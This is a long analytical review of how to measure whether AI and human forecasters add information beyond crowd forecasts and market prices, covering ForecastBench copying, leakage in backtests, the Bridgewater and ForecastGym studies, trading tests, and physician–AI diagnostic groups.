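Leave-one-out importance does little against someone who copies a good forecaster. Suppose 99 people give an event an average probability of 60%, an expert says 90%, and the event happens. Including the expert reduces the crowd's squared error by 0.0024. If a second account submits the same 90%, each account's contribution is still about 0.0023, because one forecast in a hundred hardly moves the mean. Both accounts get nearly the full weight, so the expert's opinion counts almost twice. But in the ensemble of A, B and C, a single duplicate made both copies' importance negative. Leave-one-out importance penalises duplicates only when together they have enough weight to pull the ensemble too far.

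### Numerai's payments

Numerai, a hedge fund, collects predictions of stock returns from outside data scientists and combines them into one forecast, which it calls the Meta Model. The data scientists stake Numerai's cryptocurrency on their own predictions, and a larger stake gives a prediction more weight in the combination. Numerai has rewarded them both for accuracy and for a quantity called Meta Model Contribution, which it calculates in three steps:

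1. Put the submitted predictions and the Meta Model on a common scale.
2. Subtract from the predictions whatever multiple of the Meta Model leaves a remainder uncorrelated with it.
3. Multiply the remainder for each stock by that stock's later return, measured relative to the other stocks, and average the products.

A positive result means that the part of the submission not already in the Meta Model pointed in the right direction. The calculation closely resembles Clements and Harvey's encompassing test, which also removes what the crowd can explain before checking what is left. Unlike leave-one-out importance, which measures the effect of removing a submission, this calculation measures the benefit of giving it slightly more weight.

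A participant who submits a copy of the Meta Model has no remainder and so earns nothing for contribution, but can still earn the reward for accuracy. A copy of another participant's predictions gets the same contribution score as the original. Payments are proportional to the stake, so splitting one stake between two identical submissions doesn't change the total payment. If a copier stakes new money, the Meta Model moves towards the shared predictions, which reduces the remainder and therefore the reward for both the copier and the original participant.

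## How can copying the crowd be told apart from independent judgment?

Numerai can withhold its contribution reward from a copier because it knows exactly what its own crowd predicted. Copying by a language model is harder to detect, since the crowd's forecast may have appeared in the model's prompt, search results or training data. Detecting it matters most to people who would use the model where no crowd exists, because a model that only repeats market prices is useless there.

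### Who saw the price on ForecastBench

Much of the evidence comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark whose questions are all about events that haven't happened yet. Software gathers questions every night, and the organisers release a new set every two weeks. Each set now has 250 market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. It also has 250 dataset questions, which the software writes from templates, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%.

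The organisers build each question set ten days before the forecasts are due, because surveying people takes time. They record each market's price on that day and call it the freeze value. AI teams get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, when the freeze value is about nine days old.

Models on the baseline leaderboard get no market price and no tools. On the tournament leaderboard, the organisers' own models get the freeze value, and outside teams may add search tools, extra training or anything else. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so others can't tell how they used the price.

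Like the tournament models, the superforecasters saw the market price, so neither group worked independently of the crowd. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters made forecasts over nine days, first alone and then in groups. Dominus found that all 90 market questions in the human question set came with a freeze value, which gave the market price. One superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

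### Resemblance to the price

In 2025, Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 was the most accurate model on market questions even though several newer models had joined the benchmark. They concluded that it was simply copying the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and a median difference from them of half a percentage point. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price.

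Other entries stay close to the market. Of the 531 sets of forecasts Dominus examined, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine of those were above 0.99. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a point of the price on 67% of questions.

High correlations are weak evidence of copying, though. A good forecaster who had never seen the price would also forecast close to it whenever the price was accurate. This is especially likely on ForecastBench, where about half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. Suppose the prices in a question set have a standard deviation of 35 points, and a forecaster differs from them by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation is still 0.96 despite these substantial disagreements.

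Exact matches are better evidence of copying. An independent forecaster might match a market price that is a round number, such as 1%, but has no reason to match an old price of 36.4% exactly.

Vaticinus Research points out that a forecast's distance from the market price cannot separate copying from sensible updating, even when we know that the model saw the price. Someone might study a question for hours, decide that the price already reflects everything she found, and submit that price. Her forecast would be identical to that of someone who copied the price without reading the question.

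### Running each model with and without the price

Researchers can at least measure how much a model relies on the price by running it twice on the same questions and including the price in only one of the prompts. Dominus collected 2,916 such pairs from ForecastBench's own models, over 30 runs. The price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points on the Brier Index.

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index (higher is better) |
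|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Freeze value, unchanged | 70.93 |
| Due-date price, unchanged | 72.26 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the leading AI system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the models did little better than answering 50% to every question. They did much better when given the price, but still worse than if they had submitted it unchanged, so their own adjustments seem to have reduced accuracy on balance.

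These models had no search tools, so the price was also their main source of recent information. A model that can read the news would probably gain less from seeing the price. Nobody outside the teams can check this for the leading systems, because there are no paired runs of them with and without the price.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the models copied the price or combined it sensibly with their own judgment. In 46 matched pairs from the July 2024 round, Vaticinus Research found that seeing the price moved forecasts closer to the market and improved accuracy for all 17 underlying models. Either copying or sensible updating would have that effect. But even when the models hadn't seen the price, their forecasts added almost no information to it, so the models had little judgment of their own to combine with it.

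### The copier's score

Anyone who receives the freeze value can submit it, so its score is a natural minimum standard for forecasters who saw it. Dominus calculated this score in August 2026. The due-date price had an average Brier score of 0.07694, which gives an index of 100 × (1 − √0.07694) = 72.26. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the freeze value's Brier score was 0.00759 worse. Adding this to 0.07694 gives 0.08453, or an index of 70.93.

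Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than 70.93. This threshold applies only to that day's leaderboard, because index values from different dates aren't comparable.

Murphy scored a copier, which gives the market price as its forecast, on 200 market questions from late 2025. The copier had an index of 81.5, compared with 83.8 for Murphy's own system and 82.0 for an earlier system from Cassi. Both systems had the market price in their prompts, and neither lead over the copier was large enough to rule out luck.

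### Testing 527 entries at once

Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries, all with at least 50 resolved market questions, had an accuracy that differed from the price's by more than chance. For each entry, it averaged the difference between the entry's squared error and the price's, then redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much that average varied. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

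Dominus describes this as the price the forecasters saw, but the test used the due-date price, which was ten days newer. An entry that copied the freeze value exactly would score slightly worse on average than the due-date price, and with enough questions it could be one of the 442. So fewer than 442 entries may have done significantly worse than the price in their prompts, and a few may have beaten it. The due-date price is still a fair standard for systems that could look up current prices.

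The correction is necessary because some entries will look better than the price by luck. Without it, an entry exactly as accurate as the price has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. In the uncorrected test, 437 entries were significantly worse than the price, leaving 90 that were not. If all 90 were as accurate as the price, about two should appear significantly better by chance, which matches the two that did (Cassi's entry from May 2026 and the superforecaster median).

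Dominus's correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The method, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, works as follows for a limit of 5%:

1. Calculate each entry's p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the entry were really no better than the price.
2. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
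3. Compare the smallest with 0.05/527, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on.
4. Find the last p-value that is below its threshold, and accept that entry and every entry ranked before it.

The p-values were 0.004 for Cassi, 0.017 for the superforecaster median and 0.035 for the next entry. The first three thresholds are about 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, so all three entries fail by a wide margin.

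The thresholds are looser when many results are strong. Among the entries that did worse than the price, the 442nd threshold is 0.042, compared with 0.025 in the ordinary test, so the correction raised the number that count as significantly worse from 437 to 442.

Finding no winners is less informative than it sounds, because a single outstanding forecaster could not have passed the test, however good. With 2,000 random redraws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, about five times the first threshold, so at least six entries would have had to reach that minimum together. More redraws would not have changed the result for Cassi or the superforecasters, because their p-values are well above the minimum.

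### Why it matters who was named beforehand

Dominus argues that the ordinary test is fair for Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had singled them out before the analysis. On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named Cassi the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Eight days later, *Not So Fast* defended the superforecasters on behalf of Good Judgment, a company that sells their predictions.

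Testing two forecasters instead of 527 makes it much less likely that one will pass by luck. Even a strict correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, only requires a p-value below 0.025, and both forecasters' p-values are below that.

This argument is much stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi. Researchers chose the superforecasters as a comparison in 2024, before that group had made any of these forecasts. But the Institute named Cassi because it already had a very high score on market questions, and would have done so even if that score came from luck. Dominus used data from less than four weeks later, which must have included many of the same results. A cleaner test would use only questions that resolved after July 16.

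A leaderboard's top entry may also have been lucky on many questions at once. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical forecaster in September 2024 who treats the result of the US presidential election as certain. If she guesses the winner correctly, all her forecasts about the next year's politics improve together, and she beats more honest forecasters who allowed for both results. With hundreds of entries, a few are likely to have made the right bet. Dominus's test redraws questions as if they were unrelated, so it underestimates this kind of luck. The superforecasters' results have the same problem because their 57 resolved market questions all came from one round.

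### Hiding the crowd

The most direct control is to hide the crowd's forecast. Metaculus hides its Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions, because people could otherwise earn decent scores by copying it. To encourage early forecasts, it sometimes gives this hidden period extra weight when calculating how much of a question's lifetime a forecaster covered. Spot scores also prevent this copying, because they count only forecasts made before the crowd's forecast is revealed. In its contests between bots and professional forecasters, Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

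Hiding one crowd leaves others in view. The same question may be trading elsewhere, and news articles often quote betting odds. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, in which the system's own explanation for its April 2026 forecast said that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". (Such explanations may not describe how a model really reached its answer, but this one at least confirms that the system had found the market's view.)

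Training data can also contain crowd forecasts. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023.

A researcher who wants independent forecasts has to block market pages, remove search results that quote prices, and choose questions that opened after the model's training ended. Murphy's system blocks the web addresses given in a question, which often lead to the market's own page. The block's purpose was to hide outcomes, since the system already had the price, but it would also hide a live price.

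For ambitious benchmarks, Paleka and colleagues propose measuring each model's edge over the crowd. Researchers could then show every model the market price instead of hiding it, because a model that copied the price would have an edge of zero. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model improves on the price, but it doesn't replace hiding the price, because it can't show how well the model would forecast without it.

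Scoring rules can also unintentionally reward copying. The original version of ForecastBench scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the market's latest forecast. A model that looked up the current price could get a nearly perfect score on these questions until they resolved.

### Matching the dates

The superforecasters' results suggest how much a forecaster can gain from news that arrives after the crowd's price is recorded. On 56 market questions, Vaticinus Research reports a Brier score of 0.087 for the superforecasters' median and 0.131 for the market, apparently using the freeze value. Dominus used the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round and reports 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the market. The superforecasters' lead is 0.044 in the first comparison and 0.017 in the second, so more than half of their apparent advantage over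 the price they saw may come from ten days of news.

For models without search tools, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* matched market prices to the date of each model's stated training cutoff, but stated cutoffs aren't fully reliable. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met President Xi that year. The model identified no meeting, but when told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions about events after the model's release.

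### Checking for leaked outcomes

Unlike copying, which makes a model look like the crowd, a leaked outcome can make it look better than the crowd and be mistaken for superior judgment. ForecastBench avoids leaks by using questions about future events. Many other studies use backtests, in which a model answers questions that have already resolved while researchers try to keep later information from it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, cautions against trusting claims based on backtests that models match the best human forecasters, partly because many of the studies acknowledge leaks.

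Limiting a search engine to old pages doesn't keep out all later information. Websites update pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using what people now find important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

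The choice of questions can also reveal answers. One dataset contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered in this way without forecasting. They recommend keeping a question only if researchers could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the time of the test.

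Murphy's backtest limited searches by date, used a second language model to remove pages with later information, cut off data series at the forecast date, and blocked pages likely to contain the answer. Another model then audited the search results for half of the questions. By its count, the filter had caught 320 of 341 leaks but had also removed 577 harmless results.

Only 1.5% of the results that reached the forecasting system contained a leak, but at least one leak got through on 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which the system searched the web. The audit didn't measure how much these leaks changed the forecasts. Scoring the system again without those 14 questions would be a simple way to check.

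## Do AI forecasts improve on market prices and human crowds?

Researchers have been combining language models' forecasts with human ones since at least 2024, when Halawi, Zhang and colleagues published *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. Their system retrieved information before forecasting and came close to the calibration of the crowds on five forecasting sites, according to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026). *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) reports that a blend with 20% of the weight on the system and 80% on the crowd outperformed either alone. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues tested whether human forecasts could improve those of models. Models became 17% to 28% more accurate when they saw the median human forecast. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better, so the models made poorer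 use of the human forecast than a fixed formula would have.

### A blend that beat the market

The clearest positive result since then comes from Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster. Ten copies of a language model (normally OpenAI's o3) research each question separately and choose their own searches. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the copies and runs more searches to settle them. Its corrected forecast replaces the copies' average forecast only if it has high confidence in the correction. A fixed formula then moves the probability away from 50%.

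Alur and colleagues tested the system on markets about politics, economics and technology that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025. Each market had been open for at least a week and had at least 5,000 contracts traded. They used five dates for each of the 322 markets, which gave 1,610 questions.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Weight in the blend (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
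| Market price | 0.111 | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Blend | 0.106 | |

To get a held-out score for the blend, the researchers left out one question at a time, fitted the blend's weight on the rest and scored the blend on the omitted question. If they left out single questions rather than whole markets, four other questions from the same market, with the same outcome, stayed in the fitting data. This probably matters little, because there is only one weight to fit. The published figures imply that a plain average of the system's forecast and the market price, which needs no fitting, would have scored about 0.107. They also imply that the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points, so the system was not copying the market.

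The interval for the weight is less reliable. If the bootstrap resampled individual questions instead of whole markets, the true interval could be about twice as wide and would then include zero.

Leaks are a bigger worry, because the system answered these questions after the events. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of its search results contained later information. On ForecastBench questions, removing everything their checker flagged changed the score by less than 0.001. But they don't report this check for the blend with the market price, where leaks would matter most. If a leak reveals an outcome and the system forecasts it with certainty, giving the system a third of the weight removes more than half of the price's squared error. Such leaks on about 8% of the questions could produce the whole improvement from 0.111 to 0.106, if the blend equalled the price on the rest. Ten agents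 search on every question, so leaks in 1.65% of the results could affect a much larger share of the questions.

The system's live test rules out leaks of this kind, and in that test the system scored slightly better than the market price. An equal-weight average of the two would therefore also have beaten the price, but the test covered only 64 markets, which is too few to rely on.

### Almost nothing beyond the price

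Vaticinus Research ran a far larger study and found that AI forecasts added hardly any information to the market price. The study covers 370,972 forecasts from 342 combinations of model and prompt, across 25 rounds of ForecastBench between July 2024 and May 2026. It measured what each combination added by incremental log-likelihood, the gain in fit per question from adding the model's forecast to a regression that already contains the price.

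After a correction for overfitting, the average gain was 0.0012 nats, enough to raise the probability given to the actual outcome from 60% to 60.07%. The superforecasters averaged 0.091 nats, enough to raise it from 60% to about 66%.

Newer models did no better. The average gain fell by 0.004 nats a year (95% interval 0.002 to 0.008). Models released by mid-2024 averaged +0.0014 nats, and those released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. The lack of growth is more credible than the decline, because the 2026 rounds had only about 40 to 100 resolved questions each, so the correction for them was 0.005 to 0.0125 nats, larger than the yearly trend. A held-out test on the July 2024 questions gave −0.001 nats, so the near-zero result in that round doesn't depend on the correction.

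Vaticinus Research develops its own forecasting systems, which gives it a stake in how people judge such systems. Its code and the forecasts are public, so others can check the result.

A few systems could be useful even though the average is low. If one combination in twenty added 0.02 nats and the others added nothing, the average would be 0.001. Many of the entries were weak, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, and ForecastBench's own models could not search the web, though some prompts supplied news articles. We can't tell from these data which systems, if any, are useful, because individual models' encompassing weights are too noisy to rank. Llama 3.1 405B comes first when each model's results are pooled across rounds, at 0.013 nats, but that figure is partly luck because it is the highest of many.

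Outside teams' systems, which could use research tools, averaged 0.004 nats, compared with 0.0012 for ForecastBench's own models. This advantage almost disappears when the best round is excluded, and Vaticinus Research treats it only as a hint that research adds more than model size does.

### How firm is the human figure?

The superforecasters' result is based on much less data, from 23 people and 56 market questions in one round. Each person answered about 28 of the questions, and each regression fitted three numbers to those answers. The forecasters also answered overlapping sets of questions and had discussed them in groups, so their results are not 23 independent tests.

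A fairer comparison scores both groups on the same 56 questions, where the superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models added −0.003. The difference is 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The superforecasters probably added more than the models, but the size of their lead is very uncertain. Vaticinus Research's headline ratio of 75 to 1 is even less informative, because dividing by a number close to zero makes the ratio unstable.

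Another problem is that the price in this comparison was apparently the freeze value, so some of the human gain may come from ten days of later news, which models without search tools could not read.

Dominus found that the superforecasters' median also beat the market price from the due date, so part of their gain would probably remain in a fairer test. Repeating the regression with that price would show how much.

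### Why the two studies disagree

Their results are in different units, but for a small improvement, the gain in log score is about the gain in Brier score divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability. By this rule, the Bridgewater blend added roughly 0.02 nats, which is nearly 20 times Vaticinus Research's average for models and about a quarter of its figure for superforecasters.

Search is the most plausible explanation. Alur and colleagues ran their system on 76 ForecastBench market questions, varying whether it could search and whether the prompt included the market price. The market price alone scored 0.096.

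| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Without search, the system's forecast scored 0.103, worse than the 0.096 of the market price it was given. Most of ForecastBench's own models also do worse than the price they are given. With search, the system improved on the price. In the live test, the system's score on the 64 markets also worsened without search, from 0.100 to 0.361, which is far worse than answering 50% to everything.

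How a system searches also affects its score. On the larger set of 498 ForecastBench questions, three fixed searches through the weaker of two search services improved the score only from 0.123 to 0.122. Letting the agents choose their own follow-up searches through the better service improved it to 0.114.

Missing news can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, individual models' Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's even when the prices dated from the end of the models' training.

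The Bridgewater system also combines ten runs, uses a supervisor and corrects for caution, while most ForecastBench entries are single answers to a standard prompt. Combining runs can't supply missing facts, but it can reduce noise that would otherwise hide a small amount of useful information. In the Bridgewater tests, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.118 to 0.114.

The questions also left different amounts of room for improvement. Many ForecastBench prices are already close to 0% or 100%. If a price of 97% is well calibrated, its expected squared error is only 0.029, so even a very well-informed model can't reduce it by much. The Bridgewater markets were harder, with an average squared error of 0.111.

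### Search results are not enough

*ForecastGym*, the most recent test, found in November 2026 that language models added nothing to the market price even when they had search results. Tao and colleagues chose 150 questions from the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. Every two days, they recorded what four search services returned for each question. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the recorded results to the models, so the models could see nothing published after each recording. They also hid any item that showed the market price. They could score 144 of the questions.

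| Forecast shortly before the event | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| Best of the four main models (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0.217 |
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half price | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths price | 0.179 |

The last row uses the weights from Halawi and colleagues, but this time the blend did slightly worse than the price. By the condition from Mambelli and colleagues, no positive weight on the models would have made the blend beat the price, because the mean squared difference between the models' mean and the price (about 0.034, inferred from the scores) is smaller than the gap between their Brier scores (0.043). Over all the recorded dates, the best weight is almost exactly zero.

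The test's 144 questions are too few to rule out a contribution as small as the Bridgewater system's. The models also weren't the strongest available, but GPT-6.1 Sol, released after the questions resolved, still trailed the market at 0.208.

The forecasting models also couldn't run their own searches. They read extracts from the results of queries that another model had planned in advance. Tao and colleagues asked a language model to explain the 111 cases in which the forecasts trailed the market by the most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts that the models hadn't received as to facts they had misread. For one album, every projection of first-week sales in the search results was 46,000 or lower, while the market gave a 99% chance to more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Because the judging model knew the outcomes, it may have picked out facts that looked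 decisive only in hindsight.

The models' forecasts occasionally reflected new information before market prices did. One market still gave a review score less than a 50% chance of passing 90 after scores above 90 had appeared on the web. The models raised their forecasts sharply, while the market price moved slowly.

Nearly all of the models' deficit against the market came from questions about culture, such as album sales and awards, and other subjects outside sport. On ordinary sports contracts, such as who would win a match, the models were within 0.004 of the market. The Bridgewater study had no sports questions, so the two studies differ in questions as well as methods. Only 41 of the 150 *ForecastGym* questions fell outside sports and culture, too few for a good test of the subjects on which the Bridgewater blend did well.

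### A market price is not a fixed standard

It should be easier to add information to a thinly traded market than to a busy one, because fewer people have looked for mistakes in the price. The Bridgewater team calls its markets liquid, but if each contract pays a dollar, a market could qualify with less than $5,000 of trading. Vaticinus Research also describes its reference prices as liquid, but they include forecasts from Metaculus, which isn't a market, and prices from Manifold, where people have mostly bet play money. So liquidity alone can't explain why one study found added information and the other didn't. Neither study reports how the AI's contribution changes with trading volume, which would be a more direct test.

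Some prediction markets forecast poorly, so beating their prices would be little evidence of a model's judgment. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared 16 markets with forecasts sent to FluSight, a hub that collects statistical models of influenza in the US. The markets ranked at the 17th percentile of the submissions. The best combination of the markets and FluSight's ensemble gave the markets no weight, which means they added nothing to the ensemble.

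Language models may also improve on market prices in specialised markets. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied contracts on whether companies would mention particular words in their earnings calls. Combining the market's probability with a language model's forecast improved the predictions. Companies' past calls are obvious evidence for such questions, and models can read many of them quickly. The result may not hold for forecasts of elections or wars.

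Models can also be compared with human crowds that don't trade. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and reported that the leading ones appeared to beat the human crowd on the Brier score, but not a group of experts. If the crowd's forecasts were from the same dates as the models', an equal-weight average of the crowd and one of those leading models would also have beaten the crowd.

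### Models that can see the price

Prophet Arena is a benchmark that gives every model the same news and the latest market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events, about three-quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. Most of the other models highlighted in the paper scored worse than the market prices they had been shown.

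GPT-5 could have scored 0.187 by copying the market price, so only the remaining 0.003 could be evidence that it improved on the price. We can't tell from the overlapping margins of error whether that difference is luck. Because GPT-5 and the market forecast the same events, a more useful calculation would take the difference between their scores on each question and put a confidence interval around the average.

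Several leading models did better than the market when they forecast long before an event, but the market overtook them as the event approached. Yang and colleagues dropped all forecasts from the last three hours, because access to breaking news matters more than reasoning at that stage. This is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but it removes the period when the market is strongest. In *ForecastGym*, however, the models did worse than the market no matter how far away the event was.

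In *ForecastGym*'s one experiment with visible prices, Gemini 3.8 Flash moved its forecasts about halfway toward the market price. Seeing the price improved its Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so the model would have done better by copying the price.

### Better models may add less

Vaticinus Research cites *Crowdsourced versus Large Language Models Forecasting* (Jeddi, Segovia-Martín and Servan-Schreiber, 2026) for the "accuracy–correlation effect". As models become more accurate, their forecasts correlate more strongly with the human consensus, so they add less when combined with it.

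A much more accurate model can add less to a crowd if its errors are more correlated with the crowd's. For example, if the crowd has a root mean squared error of 0.30, an older model might have an error of 0.36 and an error correlation of 0.7 with the crowd, while a newer model has an error of 0.31 and a correlation of 0.9. By the formula for the best blend, the older model improves the crowd's Brier score by 0.0030 and the newer one improves it by 0.0021.

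Higher correlation doesn't always have this effect, since a more accurate model can be more similar to the crowd and still add as much. If the newer model's correlation had risen only to 0.8, it would have added 0.0065, about twice as much as the older one. We can't tell from an accuracy leaderboard which of these happened. Vaticinus Research's flat trend fits the first case better, but models that never added much would produce the same trend.

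### Trading profit as evidence

If a model knows something that the market doesn't, it should be able to make money. The connection with encompassing tests is exact. Suppose a trader buys contracts in proportion to how far the model's forecast is above the price, and bets against the event in the same way when the forecast is below it. Before costs, her average profit per question is the average of

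(outcome − price) × (model − price)

This is the same product as in the encompassing test with weights that sum to one. Model A in the invented example would earn 0.035 per question if the crowd's forecasts were prices. So if a model's average profit before costs is positive, it should get positive weight in a blend with the price.

Trading is a stricter test than blending forecasts because trading has costs. Kalshi charges up to 1.75 cents for a contract that pays a dollar, and a trader also loses half the gap between the buying and selling prices. A model whose information is worth one cent per contract would improve a blended forecast but lose money trading at the maximum fee.

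The Bridgewater scores imply a profit of at least 7 cents per contract before costs. That would comfortably cover Kalshi's fee, but perhaps not the gap between buying and selling prices in a quiet market. A profit that large would be surprising in markets that other people were watching. It could come from leaked outcomes or from recorded prices at which nobody could have traded. Alur and colleagues note that their comparison ignores transaction costs. A live trading test would be a good check on their result.

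*ForecastGym* simulated trading with costs. Whenever a model's forecast was more than five points from the price, the simulation bought a dollar's worth of the side the model favoured. If it sold at the next recorded price, usually two days later, it lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar. The loss was statistically significant for three of the four models. Trading costs explain some of the loss, but prices also tended to move away from the models' forecasts, as we would expect if the market was right. Holding the contracts until the outcome reduced the loss to 4 to 6 cents per dollar, but the margins of error were around 25 cents, so this test could not have detected a modest profit.

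Prophet Arena's strategy bet a dollar on every market, however small the difference between the forecast and the market price. It returned 94 cents per dollar with GPT-5's forecasts and 90 cents with the market's own probabilities, each with a margin of error of about 4 cents. GPT-5's forecasts may have contained some information that the market price lacked, but not enough for this strategy to break even. These results don't show whether betting only on large differences would have done better.

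The most impressive profits come from shares. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a language model search the web and score about 1,000 large US companies every trading day from April 2025. The 20 shares it ranked highest gained about 50% in nine months, compared with 26% for the index. After adjustment for standard risk factors, they beat the market by 0.184% a day. The model scored the companies before each day's trading, so leaked outcomes can't explain the result.

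The evidence for this profit is still limited. The reported t-statistic of 2.46 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04% to 0.33% a day. The advantage shrank quickly when portfolios included shares below the top-ranked ones, and the model could not identify losers at all. Chen and Pu put trading costs at less than a tenth of the profit, or under 0.02% a day. If replacing the portfolio had cost 0.1% a day, it would have used up more than half of the profit.

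Survivorship bias makes any single success hard to interpret. People are more likely to publish a profitable strategy than a losing one, and traders usually switch off bots that lose money. A useless strategy has about a 0.7% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2.46 by luck. If 100 research groups each tried one, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would reach it. Recording forecasts in advance, as Chen and Pu did, prevents hindsight within a study but doesn't reveal how many other strategies failed. To reveal that, researchers would have to register every strategy before trading and report the losses too.

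## How is added value measured in diagnosis and labelling?

Diagnosis and labelling differ from forecasting in two ways that affect how we can measure what a model adds. Doctors and data labellers usually choose between categories, such as benign and malignant, instead of giving probabilities. Also, often nobody learns the truth for certain, whereas forecasters can eventually check their forecasts against events.

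Groups can't average categories, so they vote. A new member matters only when its vote changes the result. Suppose three doctors vote on whether a lesion is malignant and a model joins them with one vote. The model can only turn a two-to-one majority into a tie. If ties go to the original majority, even a model that is always right adds nothing. If the same model had two votes, it would correct every two-to-one mistake but no unanimous ones.

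The standard of truth matters even more. It is often an expert's verdict in diagnosis and the majority view of the annotators, the people who label the data, in labelling. If the majority defines the truth, the crowd is right by definition, so no model can improve on it.

### Groups of physicians and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested mixed groups of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, all now old (including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus), each listed the five most probable diagnoses for every case.

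The researchers combined the answers in four steps:

1. Match each diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary, so that synonyms count as the same answer.
2. Give a diagnosis one point if someone ranked it first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on.
3. Multiply the points by a weight based on accuracy. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one.
4. Add up the points and rank the diagnoses.

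The researchers used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test the groups. For mixed groups, they used the 1,928 cases that at least five physicians had diagnosed, and combined one to five physicians with either a single model or all five models.

Adding a model improved physician groups of nearly every size. Adding either of the two best models, or all five together, helped more than adding another physician. The five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians, but adding one physician still improved the models' combined result. Physicians helped the weakest model most and the best model least, so they might add less to today's models.

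The table shows how often one side listed a correct diagnosis that the other had missed. The ranges cover the five models.

| Who missed the correct diagnosis | Share of all cases | Who listed it instead | Share of the missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| One model | 34–54% | Five physicians combined | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | One model | 31–51% |
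| Five physicians combined | 22% | One model | 17–32% |

The physicians' and models' errors overlapped considerably. One physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in at most 38% of those that a model had missed, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone. Still, each side could supply some diagnoses that the other had missed. Based on the last row, a single model could do this for five physicians in at most 4% to 7% of all cases, and five physicians could do it for a single model in roughly 19% to 35%.

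Physicians and models also tended to make different mistakes when both were wrong. Two models were much more likely to agree on a wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were. In a mixed group, wrong answers were therefore spread over many diseases, while the correct diagnosis accumulated points.

Zöller and colleagues attribute the gains to these differences in error. The best evidence is that even the weakest model generally helped a little, although it was less accurate than the average physician. Accuracy must explain part of the gains from the stronger models. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the gain from adding a model with the gain from adding an equally accurate physician.

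Each case's author supplied the correct diagnosis in this study, and a panel of medical professionals checked it before anyone else answered. This kept the crowd's answers from determining which diagnosis counted as correct, but a model that gave the right diagnosis when the author was mistaken would be marked wrong. The panel may also have preferred instructive cases to routine ones, and the researchers regard the gains they measured as an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

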